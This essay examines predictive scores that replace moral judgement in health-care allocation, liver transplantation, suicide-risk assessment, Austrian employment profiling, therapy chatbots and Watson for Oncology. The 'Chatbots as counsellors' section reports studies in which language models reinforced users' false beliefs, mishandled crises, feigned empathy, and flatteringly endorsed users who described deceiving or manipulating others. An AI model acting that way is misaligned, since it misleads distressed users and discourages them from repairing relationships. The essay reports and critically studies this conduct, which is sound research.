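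Leaving affected people out of an outcome estimate can change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues discuss Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal for hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. If surgeons gave the operations planned for the riskiest 10 percent of patients to lower-risk patients instead, they would avoid 10,512 operations on people who die too soon to benefit. They would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that about four people lose an operation because of a wrong prediction for every futile operation avoided.

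But somebody else gets each of those operations. If the people who get them count equally, the 38,533 postponements roughly cancel out, and the 10,512 averted operations are a gain. A patient who has already agreed a date with her surgeon may reply that a hospital owes her something it doesn't owe a stranger who is still waiting, and the forecast can't show whether she is right.

### Costs in place of needs

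The health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the developers trained the software to predict each patient's costs for the following year. They had sensible reasons: one aim of the programme is to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and sicker patients usually cost more. As a forecast of costs, the score also treated Black and White patients alike. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

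However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues trace this to spending, which was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, even for people with insurance, and distrust and doctors' attitudes may also reduce the care that Black patients receive. The software did not use race as an input. It gave low scores to people who were ill but got little treatment because it correctly predicted that they would cost little.

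To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's records. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in a year. Each model did reasonably well at predicting all three outcomes. Yet Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total costs, and 26.7 percent when it was chronic conditions. The hospital couldn't choose between the models on accuracy alone. Someone had to decide whether patients should get a nurse's time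 because they are ill or because their care is expensive. Even a count of illnesses is only a proxy for need, since a patient with one severe illness may need more help than a patient with three mild ones.

Coston and colleagues report that children with high removal scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries. The developers of the Allegheny tool concluded from this that removal is a reasonable proxy for harm. But health costs would have passed a similar test as a proxy for illness. Costs rise with illness on average, and that average concealed a large difference between Black and White patients.

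### Five years on the liver list

The care score looks only one year ahead, so it may favour a patient who is about to have an expensive operation over one whose diabetes will blind him in ten years. In liver transplantation, the choice of period has become a public controversy. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, began matching livers to adults on a national list by predicted benefit. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, it expected to gain more years of life from the livers and to reduce deaths among people waiting. NHSBT defines the Transplant Benefit Score as

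$$\text{TBS} = M_2 - M_1$$

Here $M_2$ is the patient's estimated survival over the next five years if he gets this liver, and $M_1$ is his estimated survival over the same period if he stays on the list. Survival beyond five years adds nothing to either number. The table gives an invented example, in years.

| Patient | Survival without transplant | Survival with transplant | Full gain | Gain within five years |
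|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 30 | 3 | 40 | 37 | 2 |
| Man of 65 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |

A five-year score puts the man first, although the woman would gain more than three times as many years.

Real predictions follow a similar pattern. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a statement by patient groups, quotes research which found that older patients are predicted to benefit more than many younger patients with urgent disease, even when the older patients don't meet the minimum criteria for the waiting list. In modelling based on patients at a Scottish transplant unit, the median predicted survival over five years (about 1,826 days) for those aged 60 or over was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, it was 861 and 1,573 days. Most of the gap in benefit therefore comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Because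 the predictions stop at five years, the decades that younger patients may live afterwards don't reduce the gap.

The scheme has achieved much of what its designers wanted. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplantation did not get worse. Younger patients can accept these results and still object to the aim the designers chose. Counting survival over a longer period would help them, but doctors know less about survival at twenty years than at five. Somebody would also have to decide whether several decades of life for a woman of 30 justify letting a man of 65 die next year.

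The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) announced a review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form. The review committee has since finished its work, and NHSBT's *Medical Director Bulletin* describes the next stage as implementation. NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October of that year, still offers livers through the scheme.

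### Forecasts and the effects of decisions

The liver score compares two predictions for the same patient under different decisions. Most scores, including the care score, contain only one prediction, which describes what tends to happen to similar people under the treatment they have been getting. Let $Y$ be 1 if a patient survives and 0 if he dies, and let $X$ be what the records contain about him. An ordinary forecast estimates

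$$P(Y=1 \mid X)$$

If $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes with and without treatment, the benefit of treating him is

$$P(Y_1=1 \mid X) - P(Y_0=1 \mid X)$$

An estimate of risk under current care can be accurate and still mislead someone deciding whether to change that care. Wang and colleagues mention an algorithm that gave patients with asthma a low risk of returning to hospital. Their risk was low because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that gave them less care because of the low estimate would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

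Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems avoid estimating how much each patient would benefit from extra care only by assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. This assumption is often plausible, but a nurse may do more for someone with early diabetes than for someone whose illness nobody can now slow down.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions nevertheless need only a forecast. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, so a person deciding whether to take one just needs to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no policy problem in which officials could find the best intervention without estimating its effects.

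Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. If doctors switch off a patient's ventilator because a model predicts his death, he will probably die, and the hospital will count the prediction as correct even if he would have recovered. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a less obvious example. A medical centre wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

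Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Survivors when the centre treated everyone | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, still treated | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing, no longer treated | 40 | 20 |

In this example, twenty more people die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A centre that checked only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

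The centre could notice the problem by checking calibration, which means comparing predicted rates with real ones. The model forecasts 40 percent survival for a group in which only 20 percent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, adopting it has changed nobody's chances. Either doctors treat patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it has no effect. But poor calibration isn't a reliable sign of harm, since a model that warns of heart attacks will also be poorly calibrated if doctors prevent them. And if the centre retrained its model on the new records, the model would correctly forecast 20 percent, so checking calibration would no longer reveal the continuing harm.

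These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. For real hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients with those of caregivers who don't have it. Such a trial can measure how using the model affects survival and side effects, but it can't determine how many weeks of sickness an extra month of life is worth.

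### From a probability to a decision

Suppose an official has a reliable probability $p$ that a case is a true one, such as a child who is in danger and whom a visit would protect. Compared with doing nothing, acting on a true case gains $B$ and acting on a false one costs $C$. The expected value of acting is

$$pB - (1-p)C$$

Doing nothing has a value of 0, so acting is better when $pB > (1-p)C$. Adding $pC$ to both sides gives $p(B+C) > C$, and therefore the official should act when

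$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

An estimate of 30 percent can support acting in one case and not in another. If protecting a child in danger is worth 9 and the harm of a needless visit is 1, the threshold is 1/10, and the screener should send someone, because the visit has an expected value of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2. A court deciding whether to hold a defendant might put the gain from preventing an offence at 1 and the harm of jailing a man who would not have offended at 4. Its threshold is then 4/5, and it should release the defendant, because detention has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 4 = −2.5. $B$ and $C$ have to come from people, as does the value function in the consequentialist's formula.

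The rule can also be used to infer relative values from a threshold. An office that acts whenever the probability exceeds 20 percent is treating the benefit of acting on a true case as four times the harm of acting on a false one, whether or not anyone there has said so.

Many organisations instead act on a fixed share of cases. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the care score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Allegheny County's high-risk protocol starts at roughly the top 15 percent of scores. Such limits make sense when staff are scarce, but they don't reflect how likely anyone is to need help. If the hospital's patients all became healthier, the top 3 percent would still get a nurse, though fewer of them would need one.

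Under the rule, any harm can be counted in $C$ and outweighed by a large enough $B$. Someone who believes in a right against preventive detention rejects this, and would still object if the threshold were raised to 99 percent.

### The case for illegitimacy by default

Wang and colleagues argue that problems of this sort undermine the whole class of tools they surveyed, which they call predictive optimisation. They picked eight of their 47 applications that were still in use, had serious effects on many people and were documented well enough to study, and looked for seven flaws in each. The table illustrates the flaws with their examples, some of which come from other tools.

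| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student may be likely to drop out because he is moving to another city, so extra help won't keep him |
| The target differs from the goal | A firm may predict how much an applicant will sell, though it also wants someone who is polite to customers and helps colleagues |
| The training data don't match the people judged | Some places that use one pretrial tool have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data, which leads courts to detain too many people |
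| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, with access to 137 facts about a defendant, does about as well as a simple model with two |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score can't give both the same rate of false alarms |
| People can't effectively contest decisions | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and the cabinet eventually resigned |
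| People adapt to the measure | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys |

Developers promise that their tools will be accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues think the public has accepted the tools because of these promises, and they treat keeping the promises as a minimum condition of legitimacy. They expect new tools to have the same flaws, because the flaws arise from ordinary steps in building any such model. They therefore put the burden of proof on developers, rather than requiring critics to prove harm for each new tool. They would demand more of a tool that helps courts detain people than of one that helps a travel agency guess who wants a holiday.

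Wang and colleagues found some evidence of all seven flaws in all eight tools, but its strength varies. For COMPAS, the evidence is concrete on six flaws. For Velogica, the life-insurance tool, it is partial or circumstantial on all seven, which may reflect how little the company publishes. Wang and colleagues also drew the flaws from past controversies, so finding them again shows that they are common, but not how much harm they do or whether a tool with all seven does more harm than the officials it replaced.

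### Whether people do better

People who decide without a tool share most of these flaws. A judge who sets bail doesn't know how his decision will change the defendant's behaviour. He sees arrests rather than crimes, and some defendants dress up for court to impress him. The arithmetic of false alarms applies to him too, because it holds for any calibrated forecaster when two groups reoffend at different rates. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge the complaint that human judgement doesn't require anyone to state their goals.

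Where no tool exists, officials often rely on rules about categories of people, which can also be muddled. Liu and colleagues cite Johnson and Zhang, who found that the priority categories for American housing vouchers reflected a loose mixture of local ties, health needs and traditional ideas about the deserving poor.

One clear advantage of an estimate is that its developers have to specify a target, so other people can find out what is wrong with it and change it. The care score supports this argument. Doctors could consider patients individually, and the group that finally entered the programme was 19.2 percent Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made it 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each score band would have raised it to 26.9 percent. Administrative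 rules as well as doctors affected who enrolled, but the doctors' discretion corrected very little of the error, and a different target would have corrected much more.

NHSBT has revised its liver scheme as well, updating the estimates behind the score in October 2022. PSC Support mentions an earlier adjustment to deal with an unintended consequence for patients with liver cancer. But the formal review came seven years after the scheme began, too late to help people who died in the meantime.

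Correcting an estimate also depends on access to its data and model. Obermeyer and colleagues could diagnose the problem with the care score because they had data that companies seldom share. The public can't see the data and model behind COMPAS, and defendants can't correct the records it uses about them. The argument from inspection therefore supports estimates whose makers publish the target and the threshold and check what happens to people afterwards, but it gives little support to a score that a county buys from a company that keeps this information secret.

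Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm. Their presumption is therefore less severe than it sounds, because officials must compare a tool with the other ways of deciding. They think categories are sometimes better, as with the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Officials gave priority to groups such as older people, health-care workers and people with weak immune systems, rather than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. Age captured much of what a model would have predicted, but according to Wang and colleagues, health-care workers were vaccinated early partly because they deserved it after putting themselves in danger for months. The categories were also simple enough for the public to debate.

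A ranking by risk of death would have excluded that judgement about what people deserve. It might also have saved more lives, because some young nurses got vaccines before frailer people who were more likely to die. Defenders of the categories have to argue that the country owed the nurses enough to justify that risk.

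## Predicted outcomes and human judgement in counselling

In counselling, the client usually makes the decision and has to live with it, while the counsellor helps her think. A health official who ranks people for a vaccine, by contrast, decides on their behalf. If an estimate replaces moral judgement in counselling, it therefore mostly replaces the client's own judgement.

### Helping without steering

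Genetic counsellors have made this division of labour a professional ideal. Before the 1940s, many geneticists hoped to improve the population by influencing who had children. Later counsellors adopted non-directiveness to distance themselves from eugenics. *Shared decision making and non-directiveness in genetic counselling* describes non-directiveness as helping clients reach the decisions that are best from their own perspective, without guiding them towards, for example, having a test or ending a pregnancy. German and Swiss law both require non-directive counselling for prenatal tests and for tests that look for a disease before it causes symptoms.

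A woman of 30 whose father has Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that usually begins in middle age, has a 50 percent chance of having inherited it. A blood test can tell her whether she has. Software might predict from earlier clients that she has an 80 percent chance of being glad she took the test. A counsellor could pass this on, but would also ask why the woman wants to know now, what she would do differently after either result, and whom she would tell. Her brother has the same risk and may prefer not to know, and she may realise that she can't decide about the test without deciding what she owes him. If he later asks why she told their mother and not him, she will need reasons of her own, which a forecast of her satisfaction won't give her.

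Counsellors probably cannot be as neutral as the ideal requires. *Counselling the genetically 'at risk'* (1999) reports that a growing number of genetic counsellors questioned whether neutrality was desirable and recognised that it was difficult or even impossible to achieve. A counsellor can steer a couple just by mentioning a 25 percent chance of illness rather than a 75 percent chance of health. *Why Non-Directiveness is Insufficient* argues that counsellors should also support the client's ability to act as someone with relationships and responsibilities. On that view, asking about the brother is part of the job, even though it draws the client's attention to a duty she hadn't mentioned.

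Measuring counselling by its outcomes can also encourage counsellors to steer clients. The Open University gives the example of judging prenatal services by the number of tests and terminations. Critics say this would force counsellors to see only one result as success. Predicted satisfaction would be a better measure, but counsellors judged by it would still have a reason to nudge every client towards whatever most clients are glad to have done.

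### Weizenbaum and the computer therapist

A program can avoid giving advice without helping anyone to think. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a non-directive therapist in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers. The program searched each sentence for keywords and turned it into a question or an invitation to continue. If a user mentioned her mother, it might ask about her family. Weizenbaum was disturbed that people confided in such a simple program, and that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues thought such a system might one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

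In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. He objected to replacing people in any role that involves respect, understanding and love between human beings, including therapy. He thought a computer could not confront human problems in human terms because it hasn't grown up in a family or had to face its own death.

Weizenbaum did not base this objection on how well the machine performs, so better software would not refute it. A consequentialist would call that a defect in the objection. Someone who can't afford a therapist may prefer a program to nothing, and people have long got help from diaries and self-help books, which don't understand them either. But a diary doesn't give the impression of understanding, as the program does. Weizenbaum's argument is more persuasive when a client believes that someone cares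 about her and then discovers that she was talking to a program.

### Whether to have a child

Some decisions are hard to settle by predicted satisfaction even when the data are good. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that having a first child is one of them. Before becoming a parent, a person can't know what it will be like for her, so she can't tell how much she will value it. Parenthood may also change what she cares about, so if she later reports that she is satisfied, she may be judging by values she didn't hold when she made the choice.

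Suppose a 34-year-old woman loves her work and travels often, and her partner wants a child. On a scale of 0 to 10, she rates her present life 7 and life with a child 4. A model correctly predicts that motherhood would change her values and that she would then rate her life 9. If she stays childless, her values and her rating will stay the same. Predicted satisfaction therefore favours having the child. But a drug that made her content with a life she now despises could also produce a 9, so she may reasonably ask why she should defer to the values of someone she has not become and may not want to become.

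In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people give some weight to the values of their past and future selves. In a simplified version, she gives her present values a weight of $w$ and her later values a weight of $1-w$. The value of having the child is then

$$4w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 5w$$

Staying childless is worth 7 either way, so she should have the child if $w$ is below 0.4. The model can supply the 9, but she has to choose $w$, which may be as hard as the original decision. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become.

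Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in a 2015 reply to Paul that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. Someone who has never broken a leg has good reason to expect it to be bad, because other people have told her so. Similarly, if most parents who once doubted whether to have children are glad they did, someone with similar doubts has evidence that she would be glad too. Paul worries that a person who decided only on such evidence would be alienated from her own choice.

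The reply seems right that parents' reports are evidence, and it would be foolish to ignore them. But few parents like to admit that they regret having a child, and those who chose to have one may differ from a woman who is unsure. The reply also deals better with her ignorance of what parenthood is like than with her change of values, because even honest reports come from people whose values parenthood has already changed.

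A counsellor advising a woman whose partner wants a child might give her figures on sleep, money and how couples get on after a birth. The counsellor might then ask whether she would want a child if her partner didn't, and what she would owe to a child she had mainly to please him. A score that predicts only the mother's satisfaction does not take the child into account.

### Suicide-risk scores

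Mental health services have used estimates to help decide who gets treatment. When a patient comes to hospital after self-harm, staff may use a questionnaire or a model to rate the patient's risk as high or low, and give those rated high-risk closer observation or faster follow-up. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies of such models, covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed groups of people to see who died by suicide, the models had rated 45 percent of those who died as high-risk (the pooled sensitivity) and 95 percent of the others as low-risk (the pooled specificity).

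These figures are less impressive once one considers how rare suicide is. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk to whom the predicted event happens. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $\pi$ the base rate (the share of the whole group to whom it happens), then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Spittal and colleagues use a base rate of 2 percent for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, or 200 deaths among 10,000 patients. A model with the pooled accuracy would rate 90 of those 200 patients as high-risk, along with 490 of the other 9,800. Its positive predictive value (PPV) would be 90/580, or about 16 percent, and it would rate the other 110 patients who died as low-risk. The same model would have a very different PPV in groups with a much higher or lower base rate.

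| Event within a year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 15.5% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 63.2% |

Even the last figure overstates how useful the model is to doctors, who mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks. Over a shorter period the base rate is lower, and therefore so is the PPV.

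A tool's PPV describes only its high-risk ratings, so a low PPV doesn't mean that most of its ratings are wrong. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) gives suicide-risk tools a PPV of less than 5 percent and incorrectly infers that they are wrong over 95 percent of the time. The model in the example would rate 600 of the 10,000 patients wrongly, or 6 percent. That error rate is weak evidence that the model is useful, since a doctor who rated everyone low-risk would be wrong about only 200.

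Whether 16 percent is high enough to justify acting depends on what staff would do. Under the threshold rule, the more burdensome an unnecessary intervention would be, the higher the probability needed to justify it. Compulsory admission is a large burden, and most of the people admitted because of the score would not have died that year. A telephone call is a very small one, but the 9,420 patients rated low-risk would still have about a 1.2 percent chance of dying by suicide within the year, which seems ample reason to call them as well. Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate for screening or for allocating treatment, and that every patient whom a hospital treats for self-harm should get an assessment of needs and effective aftercare.

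### What replaces the score

Official advice in England had already moved in this direction. *Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises staff not to use risk tools, or categories such as low, medium and high, either to predict suicide or further self-harm or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. In 2025 NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* applied this approach to all mental health practitioners in England and called it "unacceptable" to continue sorting patients by fixed risk categories.

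NHS England gives two main reasons. The first is that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. The second is what it calls the low-risk paradox. Five people a day in the UK die by suicide while in contact with mental health services, and practitioners had rated four of the five as having low or no risk at their last contact.

The paradox is weaker evidence against prediction than it appears. If a service rates 95 percent of its patients as low-risk and 80 percent of the suicides occur among them, the other 5 percent of patients account for 20 percent of the suicides, four times their share, so the ratings contain some information. But because most of the deaths are still in the low-risk group, a low rating is a bad reason to send someone home without help.

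NICE recommends that a mental health professional talk in private, as early as possible, with a person who has self-harmed, to explore why they did it, what matters to them, which treatment they would prefer and what other support they need. It asks professionals to consider each episode separately, because a person's reasons may change. NHS England illustrates what professionals can learn this way with the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business help keep him safe. Jamil and the practitioner can use this to write a safety plan that lists his warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. A risk score might put him in the same category as a man whose main problem is an abusive partner, even though the two need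 very different help.

The assessment still involves predicting that drinking will make Jamil less safe. But this forecast identifies something he could change, and he can dispute it. It also leaves moral questions open. NHS England allows practitioners to break confidentiality when there is an immediate risk to life, but if Jamil does not want his brother called, a practitioner considering the call has to judge whether the danger justifies it.

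Asking patients about themselves may be nearly as accurate as using a risk scale. According to the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*, a 2017 study found that most risk scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and that some did considerably worse. Other studies comparing formulas with professional judgement also often find similar accuracy. In counselling, similar accuracy is a reason to prefer talking with patients, because the conversation can also be part of the treatment.

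### The case for better models

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticise the guidance, pointing out that NICE's evidence review included only two studies. Both measured how well staff predicted repeated self-harm, and neither tested whether using a tool changed what happened to patients. The committee based its advice mainly on its members' experience. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that services might deny care to people with low scores, but nobody has established whether this happens more often with tools than without them. They also object that NHS England extended the advice to other patients without a new review. The article discloses that Fazel helped develop some of these tools.

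Spittal and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing evidence on accuracy, most of which counts against the models. However, they judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias. Seyedsalehi and Fazel think researchers could avoid many of the flaws in this literature.

*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self-harm, including suicide* describes a model that predicts self-harm or suicide within 30 days among people in New South Wales who receive treatment for opioid dependence. The model might be useful for deciding whom to offer further screening or help. Its sensitivity was 69 percent, and with a threshold of 0.15 percent it flagged about 5,160 of 28,000 people a month. By the threshold rule, acting at 0.15 percent implies that helping one person who needs it is worth more than 600 needless contacts. That is a reasonable judgement if the contact is a friendly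 call, but it would be clearly unreasonable for compulsory admission.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel want the effects of models tested before services adopt them. They mention a randomised trial under way in the United States, which will compare rates of suicide attempts with and without a model. If such trials show a benefit, it might be best to use a model to prompt conversations that would not otherwise take place, and never to exclude anyone because of a low score. Services would then use the forecast to find people and work out what they need by talking with them.

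### Job chances in Austria

Employment advisers also help people decide what to do with their lives, but they control public money as well. From 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system called AMAS to estimate whether a jobseeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the inputs included age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties and earlier career, but not motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

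The system grouped people by whether their chances of finding a job were high, medium or low. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers focused on placing the high group in jobs quickly and offered the medium group all kinds of intensive support. The low group could use 90 to 95 percent of the support measures, but not the expensive specialist training.

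Advisers made the final decision. They had to discuss the estimate with the jobseeker and record any disagreement, and they could change the jobseeker's group. In its guidance, AMS distinguished the chances calculated by the computer from those set by the adviser, and told advisers to focus the conversation on the client's opportunities rather than on percentages. So an adviser who learned that a woman had just paid off her debts and found a flat could decide that her prospects were better than her score indicated.

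Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, with effect from the following January. It argued that the law did not clearly authorise this use of personal data, and that advisers might in some cases rely entirely on the computer, which would make the decision automated. European data protection law restricts such decisions. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside three years later. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS in September 2025, because advisers kept full authority to decide. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had already had to delete the data, and the project is over.

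The court relied on the advisers' training, their interviews with jobseekers and the checks on whether they were accepting the computer's results too readily. These are good safeguards, but an adviser who can override a score may still rarely do so. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm*, a study of the system, recommended training advisers and giving jobseekers rights of access and objection, so that correcting a score would not depend on the adviser alone.

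The ruling also left open whether the policy made sense. The AMS wanted to shift resources from people with low job prospects to those with medium prospects, hoping to get more people into work for the same money. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation of the model, found this would not bring the expected gains, because there was no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for the low group. The AMS needed to estimate whom the programmes would help, but its model forecast only who would find work. Even if the programmes had done more for the medium group, someone would still have had to decide whether the state owes extra help to those with the worst prospects.

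### Chatbots as counsellors

AMAS gave advisers a number to discuss, whereas a chatbot conducts the discussion itself. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built with generative AI. The trial involved 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited. Among the users, symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average, anxiety by 31 percent and concerns about weight and body image by 19 percent. These improvements were larger than in the waiting group. Users also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

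This is evidence of symptom relief, and it counts against the view that a machine can't help a distressed person. But a comparison with people on a waiting list can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's particular methods rather than from regular attention and the expectation of getting better, or that Therabot is as good as a therapist. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which nobody does for most people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

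Symptom scores don't measure moral judgement. A man who is miserable because he has treated his sister badly may feel better after he apologises to her, or after a chatbot persuades him that she deserved it. A depression questionnaire could record the same improvement in both cases.

Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University (2025) asked trained peer counsellors to try language models instructed to act as cognitive behavioural therapists, and had three licensed psychologists review simulated sessions. The team identified 15 ethical risks. The models sometimes reinforced a user's false beliefs, handled crises badly or used phrases such as "I understand" to suggest an empathy they didn't have, which is close to what worried Weizenbaum. The study doesn't compare how often the models and human counsellors make these mistakes, and newer models may behave differently.

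Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering replies made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Some participants may have been right, so the results don't prove that everyone got bad advice. But a developer who chose between models by predicted satisfaction would probably have picked the flattering one. Flattery is also directive, because it pushes people further towards what they already think.

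Some American states have begun to regulate AI therapy. In 2025 Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. In August of that year Illinois barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as taking notes on recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

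The Illinois law protects clients from unsupervised programs, but it may deny some people the kind of relief Therabot's users reported, particularly if they can't find or afford a therapist. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A woman who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she should leave her husband may not think of the conversation as therapy, and it is unclear how far the law covers it.

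## Predicted outcomes and human judgement in medicine

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments and doctors made the decisions, much as Illinois lets therapists work with treatment plans drafted by AI. In 2019, two ethicists disagreed about whether using Watson this way left the moral part of the decision to doctors and patients.

### A ranking in green, amber and red

IBM developed Watson with oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The software took the patient's age, cancer type and stage, test results and other illnesses from the medical record, and prompted the doctor to check them. It then listed possible treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended), with links to research and information about side effects. It ranked the treatments by disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without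 the cancer returning.

McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) warns that software for ranking treatments contains fixed and hidden value judgements. A ranking by disease-free survival assumes that the patient wants as much of it as possible. If she would accept a shorter life for less nausea, the treatment that suits her may be further down the list, and she may never hear why. McDougall feared a return to paternalism, but she didn't want hospitals to give up such software. She wanted "value-flexible" systems, which would respond to each patient's goals and help doctors discuss them.

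Ezio Di Nucci replied that she had confused advice with decision. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) explain that Watson supports a decision that still belongs to the doctor and patient. But they admit that the distinction between supporting a decision and making it isn't firm, because Watson produces its own answer to the question being decided. A hospital could give that answer very little weight or let it determine almost the whole decision.

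McDougall's objection doesn't depend on Watson making decisions, and Di Nucci is right that it made none. A driver whose route planner ranks roads by speed can easily choose a slower coast road, because she knows what the ranking means. But a patient who hears that a treatment is "recommended" may think it is best for her, when it means that people who had it stayed free of cancer for longer. Whether she understands the recommendation depends largely on whether her doctor explains the difference.

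Early tests of Watson measured concordance, or how often the software agreed with oncologists. In an Indian study the two agreed in 96.4 percent of lung cancer cases and 81 percent of colon cancer cases, and in a Thai study they agreed in 83 percent of cases overall. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that IBM helped to fund the Indian study, and that both studies counted a case as agreement if the oncologists' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber sections. Even if Watson's recommendations matched the oncologists' choices in every case, both could fail to reflect what a patient cared about.

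Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a better measure: value-congruence, the extent to which the treatment people choose matches their own values. They take it from research on patient decision aids (leaflets and programs that explain the options). Researchers could ask patients how much they mind side effects, then compare the choices of those whose doctors did and didn't use Watson. The timing of the questions would matter. If a patient sees a ranking by survival, concludes that survival must be what counts, and only then answers the questionnaire, her choice will match her stated values because the ranking influenced both.

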